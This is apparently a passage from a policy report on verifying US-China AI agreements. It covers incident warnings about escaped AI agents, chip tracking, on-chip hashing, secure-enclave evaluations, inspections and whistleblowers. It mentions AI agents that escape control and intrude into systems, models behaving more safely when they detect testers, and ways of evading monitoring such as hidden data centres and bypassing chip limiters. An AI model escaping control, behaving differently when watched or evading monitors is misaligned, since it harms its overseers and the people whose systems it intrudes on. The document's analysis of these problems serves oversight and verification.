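The strict trigger would not have required a warning to Beijing about the accident, which harmed no important Chinese system as far as anyone knows. A voluntary warning would still have been sensible, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish their models on the site and someone might have tampered with them. The June intrusion into an Australian government service would have met the strict trigger if it had happened in China, though according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records.

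### Telling an accident from a cover story

A government caught spying could falsely claim that an AI agent had escaped. The timing of the warning is one clue to whether the claim is true, and a small calculation shows how useful that clue is. Suppose that Chinese officials find an intrusion from the United States and, from experience, put the chance of a deliberate attack at 80 per cent. This figure and the others in the calculation are invented.

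| What Chinese officials see | How often, if it was an accident | How often, if it was an attack | Chance of an attack, given what they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning before they find the intrusion | 50% | 5% | 29% |
| A warning only afterwards | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| No warning | 10% | 55% | 96% |

In this example, an early warning lowers the estimated probability of an attack from 80 to 29 per cent, because a spy would rarely reveal an operation that was still working. The calculation gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for an attack and 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 for an accident, so the attack accounts for 0.04 out of 0.14. A late warning leaves the estimate unchanged, since an honest government and a caught spy would be equally likely to send it. Silence makes an attack seem more likely than before, which is a danger of having a channel. If developers don't have to tell their governments about accidents,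 many honest governments will be silent, and the other side may mistake their ignorance for guilt.

Officials who receive a late warning have to judge it by the evidence that comes with it. The sender can list every machine the agents touched, and the victim can check the list against its own records. A match proves that the sender has the intruder's logs, but a spy agency would have them too. The sender gives better evidence that it wasn't spying if it reveals how the agents got in, including routes the victim hasn't found, because a spy would want to keep that access. It also helps to let outsiders examine the logs, as METR did in this case, although Chinese officials would have more confidence in an investigator they had helped to choose.

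The side receiving a warning should also expect that it may mix truth and falsehood. In February 2023 China described its balloon as a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. American investigators recovered the equipment and concluded that the balloon was built for surveillance, but officials also came to think that the wind had probably pushed it off course. An AI agent's escape could likewise be a real accident in a programme that the government running it had good reasons to hide.

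## Checking that commitments are kept

The victim of a runaway agent can check a warning against its own records. Most other promises about AI concern what happens inside a company or an army, where the other government has no records of its own. It has to rely on what it can find out by itself and what the other side lets it see.

### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Arms control has worked best with large objects that only a factory can make, but an AI model is a file. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the plan for monitoring AI training that much later work builds on, and conceded that anyone who has a forbidden model's weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer chips. A country could delete the model in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy.

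A missile's range hardly changes after it leaves the factory, while a model can gain abilities after release, when users connect it to new tools or train it further. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. One of them would ban even later training above 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the size of the training run worked out below. (An operation is a single addition or multiplication.)

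The chips are also hard to classify. The same chips train chatbots, model the climate and help design weapons, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training an AI model or doing something else. His plan would therefore exempt some chips from monitoring until someone finds such a way.

Inspection also exposes secrets, since an inspector who sees enough to be sure that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may see how its owner trains the permitted ones. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure one side can endanger the other. Trump made the same point in September, in remarks to reporters that CBS News published: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

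### Two treaties with inspectors and one without

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, while each other's inspectors watched. Each side could also make short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, until the inspections ended in 2001. American inspectors lived outside the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a factory in Utah.

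The inspectors faced a problem similar to the one with chips. The Soviet Union kept a permitted long-range missile that was hard to tell from a banned one when inside its canister, and Soviet officials would not open the canisters. The banned missile carried three warheads and the permitted one carried one, so they gave off neutrons in different patterns. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the detectors that experts built to measure the difference, which let inspectors tell the missiles apart without seeing a warhead.

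The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads with shrouds, and the inspectors counted the shapes underneath. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before stopping in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Inspection rights are useful only while both governments are willing to honour them, and these inspections never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and its term ended in February 2026.

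The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. When anthrax killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Moscow blamed bad meat, and no other country had the right to inspect the site. The West learned of the secret Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, who defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Governments spent six years drafting an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Both objections would come up again in any negotiation over AI.

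*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that weapons inspectors depend on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers both this kind of scepticism and a more hopeful argument by Mauricio Baker, now at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Baker thinks that checking an AI treaty could be about as difficult as checking past nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on the chips, which, unlike software, can be physically counted.

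### Finding a large data centre

National technical means are a state's own tools for watching another state, such as satellites and signals intelligence. A state can use them without anyone's permission, and both governments already do. What they could reveal about an AI activity depends on its size.

Suppose an agreement restricts training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the size at which Biden's revoked executive order required developers to report to the government. A developer wants to finish such a run secretly in 90 days. Its chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, Shavit's figure for Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose they average 35 per cent of that speed.

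Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Each chip contributes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the developer needs about 37,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips draw about 50 megawatts (MW), as much as 40,000 American homes.

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for a group that campaigns about extreme risks, judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. Centres of that size need cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, a program that sorts satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. The 50 MW site would stand out, but under slightly different assumptions it could go undetected.

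| Change | Chips | Power | Above 10 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37,000 | 51 MW | Yes |
| The run lasts a year | 9,100 | 13 MW | Barely |
| Each chip is three times as fast and draws the same power | 12,000 | 17 MW | Yes |
| Better methods cut the work to 10²⁵ operations | 3,700 | 5 MW | No |
| The developer links ten equal sites | 3,700 at each | 5 MW at each | No |

The fourth row is the most worrying, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The approach in the last row slows the developer somewhat, since distant chips exchange data slowly.

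Deliberate concealment weakens the result further. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues mention underground sites, hidden cooling, and data centres next to power stations as possible methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 37,000 chips in the example. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power all day. Some of these mines in the United States use up to 500 MW.

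The larger gap is that a satellite can show a building but not what the chips inside it are doing. The world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate, and a developer could run the forbidden training inside a known one.

### Counting the chips

A hidden data centre still needs a supply of chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory that goes with them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Officials could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre and ask about any that went missing.

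Using public information, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It could link another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and most of the rest belong to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a more determined search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That's enough for 27 runs of the kind in the example, so counting today's stock can't rule out a secret run.

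Accounting works better for chips that factories haven't made yet. But China makes its own AI chips, and foreign officials would have to trust its production figures or inspect the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that production would stop at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Beijing would be unlikely to agree to that while American export controls make it depend on its own factories.

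This method is partly ready for use. The State Department already checks foreign buyers of American arms before and after shipment through its Blue Lantern programme, and Wasil and colleagues suggest something similar for AI chips. Buyers can evade such checks by using shell companies, and old chips can escape them. Hundreds of thousands of these chips had already been sold by 2023, when Shavit doubted that governments could find them all. Chinese officials would also have reason to suspect that a chip register was a way of enforcing export controls.

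### Checking what the chips did

Shavit's plan would let inspectors find out whether a known chip had taken part in a forbidden training run. It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it, copies the part of the model's weights that it holds, and saves a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
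3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the saved hashes.
4. The developer shows that its record would produce weights matching each hash, and the two sides check the record together without the developer handing over the model.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a developer has misused 2 per cent of its chips, inspectors who check 150 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip, because the chance of finding none is 0.98^150, or 4.8 per cent.

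The calculation assumes that every misused chip contains evidence, but the result changes little without that assumption. With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of chips would hold at least one after a month, and the chance of catching a cheat would fall only to 94 per cent.

The assumption that the misused chips are on the list matters far more than the number of checks. If the developer keeps those chips in an undeclared building, neither 150 nor 150,000 checks of the listed chips will find them.

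The 2 per cent figure is also optimistic. The 37,000 chips in the example would be 2 per cent of a stock of 1.85 million. If the stock quadrupled in a year while the forbidden run stayed the same size, they would be 0.5 per cent, and inspectors would need about 600 checks. Several companies could also pool their chips, so that each used only a few. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one. The run would then occupy fewer than one in 500 of the world's 20.2 million chips, and inspectors would need about 1,630 checks.

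The number of inspectors needed would be manageable. Shavit estimated that catching a training run slightly larger than 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end, with 90 per cent probability, would take about 6,000 checks a year across ten million chips. At his rate of 1,000 checks per inspector per year, six inspectors could do this. For a run a tenth of the size, on faster chips, he estimated that 232 inspectors would be needed, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

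The simple calculation leaves out false alarms. If one innocent chip in 1,000 looks suspicious, perhaps because its memory failed, 150 checks would implicate an honest developer about 14 per cent of the time. The agreement would need to require a second, more careful examination before anyone made an accusation.

Nobody has built the whole system. Its weakest point is that it requires trusting the company that makes the chip and its software. Wasil and colleagues cite as the closest precedent the graphics cards Nvidia sold in 2021 that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it down. By 2022 miners had found a way around the limit, without a government's resources. China is worried about backdoors. In July 2025 its Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of them in a chip sold to Chinese customers, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should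 report their location.

Equipment outside the chip might be easier for rivals to accept. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe devices that copy the data passing between chips, and power sensors that show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. Some versions would fit existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering or leaving a group of linked chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues expect that, without much more research and testing, a determined government could get round both on-chip and off-chip methods. They based their report partly on interviews with 18 experts, and RAND issued it as a working paper before formal peer review.

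Detecting a violation is useful only if the other country has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a pause in development between a leader and a rival six months behind. At first, a rival that cheated would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so two years later it would need less than six. Monitoring therefore has to become quicker and more expensive as the pause goes on. In this model, the pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the pause not worthwhile from the first day. The figures come from an invented scenario, but the senators who asked for a mutual pause would have to plan for catch-up time to shrink in the same way.

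### Inspectors on the premises

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasise that giving inspectors physical access to data centres can often replace verification tools that don't exist yet. Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and check whether a hall that the owner has declared empty contains running equipment. Wasil and colleagues also propose visits to chip factories and to AI developers, where inspectors would read training records and interview staff.

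Both countries already accept inspections of ordinary chemical plants as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member is known to have used that right since the convention took effect in 1997, probably because doing so amounts to a public accusation. An AI agreement would do better with routine visits to sites chosen at random, because choosing a site that way doesn't imply suspicion.

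On-site inspection is a mature practice for chemicals and missiles, but nobody has tried it on a rival's AI data centres. A host could doctor its records, hide unregistered chips, or move the forbidden work to an organisation that isn't on the list of AI developers. For owners who don't want foreign inspectors inside, Shavit suggests taking selected chips to a neutral site, with the data storage removed first. This protects more of the owner's secrets, but the inspectors don't see the building.

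### A test that hides the model and the questions

New START's shrouds let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. Secure enclaves offer something similar for AI. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that encrypts whatever it is working on, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed hash of the software it is running, which lets people elsewhere confirm that nobody has changed the program.

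Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that Google never saw. MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, supplied the questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. An American non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, encrypted them and judged the answers. The two sides first checked the enclave's software. They then sent in the model and the questions in encrypted form, approved the program and received the answers. The evaluators never held the model's weights. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of secret questions the same way. The researchers, many of whom work for Google, believe this was the first such test to combine one organisation's commercial model with another's private questions. A 2024 trial had used five questions and GPT-2, a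 model from 2019.

An American and a Chinese institute would find it harder to agree on the equipment. The method protects both sides only if the chip maker and the company that runs the computer don't collude. In the trial, the chips came from Intel and Nvidia, and Google owned both the model and the computers. A Google service also helped confirm that the enclave was genuine, and the evaluators couldn't inspect all of its code. A Chinese official would point out that Washington could put pressure on all of these companies, and an American official would raise a similar objection to a facility with Chinese chips.

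Baker and colleagues suggest small groups of computers that both sides guard physically. Such a facility could stand in a third country, perhaps Singapore, whose testers have already used the method. Both sides would need to pick its chips at random from ordinary stock, so that neither could tamper with them beforehand. Engineering would not be the main cause of delay, since Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing. Some of the most important tests, in which experts spend days trying to get round a model's refusals, are also hard to run inside a sealed machine.

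### Employees who talk

Western governments learned more about Soviet biological weapons from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989, than from any treaty. A large AI project also needs many people, and some of them may object to what they see and report it.

The United States already pays for this kind of information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can give people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and the SEC later awarded $83 million to three people who had reported it. An AI agreement could also offer rewards, and both governments could promise not to punish anyone who reported a violation to a joint office.

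That promise would be difficult for China, where telling foreigners about a strategic laboratory could count as espionage. An American engineer might also face charges for passing secrets to a Chinese official. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews, because an employer can block an anonymous telephone line more easily than it can refuse a scheduled meeting. If everyone is interviewed, nobody can tell who disclosed something. The interviewer still has to judge whether someone is lying, perhaps with a government minder waiting outside.

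Baker and colleagues think these methods are the easiest to start with because they need no new technology, but can't say how well they would work. A government can defeat them by using a small group of people it trusts. This is easier for research than for large training runs, since a few people can develop a new technique without a data centre full of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, and inspectors might have to combine many such partial methods.

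### A promise to test leaves no trace

Bessent's proposal that developers test advanced models before release sounds far more modest than a limit on training. It is harder to check.

A test of 50 attempts at a simulated cyberattack, with 100 million tokens for each, the limit AISI used, would take 5 × 10²¹ operations if the model does a trillion operations per token, a plausible figure for a large model. That is one part in 20,000 of the training run in the first calculation. A single server with eight chips could finish the test in three weeks, drawing about 11 kilowatts, roughly what an electric car draws from a home charger. No satellite or electricity record would show it, and a developer that skipped the test would leave even less to find.

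Chip inspections alone can't show that a country has tested every frontier model, because inspectors would have to know about every such model. According to Baker and colleagues, verification requires that developers declare their models truthfully, the declared models pass the tests, known data centres account for all their work, and nobody has a hidden data centre. Verifying a promise to test therefore requires every check that a limit on training would need, as well as the tests. Wasil and colleagues left the question of how to check evaluations to future research.

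Examining the products on sale is cheaper, but Baker and colleagues point out that it wouldn't reveal a model that a company or an army uses only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them safer answers than it gives its customers.

Negotiators could require developers to compute a hash of a model's weights before each release and deposit it with their own government, along with the date and the test results. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, outsiders can compute its hash, confirm that it is the model the developer tested, and repeat the test. Much of this would work now for the models that Chinese developers publish.

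Checking hashes would work badly for leading American models, because companies mostly sell access to them and keep the weights private. Chinese testers could not compute the hash of weights they don't have, and Beijing could fairly object that only one side was open to checking. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a possible remedy. A secure enclave runs the test and posts a signed result to a public register, so that customers can confirm they are using the model that passed. This would require the same trusted chips as the joint test facility.

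China has more paperwork to show than the United States because it requires security assessments and filings. Its regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms, according to The Indian Express. But no independent evaluator has a continuing right to be inside a Chinese laboratory while it develops a model. American officials could ask for the filing dates for a list of models. If Chinese officials asked for the same, Washington could give them only what developers had volunteered.

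A dated record of a test would not show how hard the testers had tried, and a weak test is a more likely violation than a skipped one. Outsiders could detect a weak test of a published model by testing the model harder and getting a much worse result. But friendly governments have also gotten different results from the same model, so a difference should lead to questions before accusations.

### Evidence for each commitment

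A commitment is easier to check if it states what will be done and when. The White House's September fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), set a date for the next dialogue but none for the incident channel, so either government could leave the channel unopened for years without breaking the commitment.

The military promises are the hardest to check. The same drone can be programmed to wait for an officer's approval or to act without it, and its owner can change the software on the way to the battlefield. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions a proposal, drawn from the INF experience, to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. For weapons, that might mean a separate physical switch that an observer could see. Neither military has offered to show the other anything like this.

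| Commitment | Best available evidence | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dialogue by a set date | Accounts published by both governments | The date passes and neither side describes a meeting |
| Warn the other side of serious incidents | Replies to regular test messages, and victims' own records | A test goes unanswered, or a victim finds an intrusion that the other government already knew about |
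| Exchange testing methods | Both sides run the same test on the same published model | The sessions take place but no tester attends, or nobody explains why the results differ |
| Test frontier models before release | A dated hash and test record, which outsiders can check only for published models | A model appears with no record, or does far worse in outside tests than its record claims |
| Keep models from helping beginners to make biological weapons | Outside tests of published models, and nothing for models in internal use | A tester gets the kind of help that the developer said the model refuses to give |
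| Protect model weights from thieves | Security audits, if developers allow them | A stolen copy turns up, perhaps months after the theft |
| Keep AI agents under control | Victims' records and independent reviews of the developer's logs | Investigators trace an intrusion to an agent that its developer had not reported |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use | Published doctrine and official statements | Possibly nothing that anyone outside could see before a launch |
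| Keep humans involved in other military decisions | Published rules, observers at exercises, and captured weapons | An argument after an attack about whether a person approved it |
| Limit or pause very large training runs | Satellites, chip registers, random checks and interviews | An undeclared data centre, missing chips, or training records that don't match the saved hashes |
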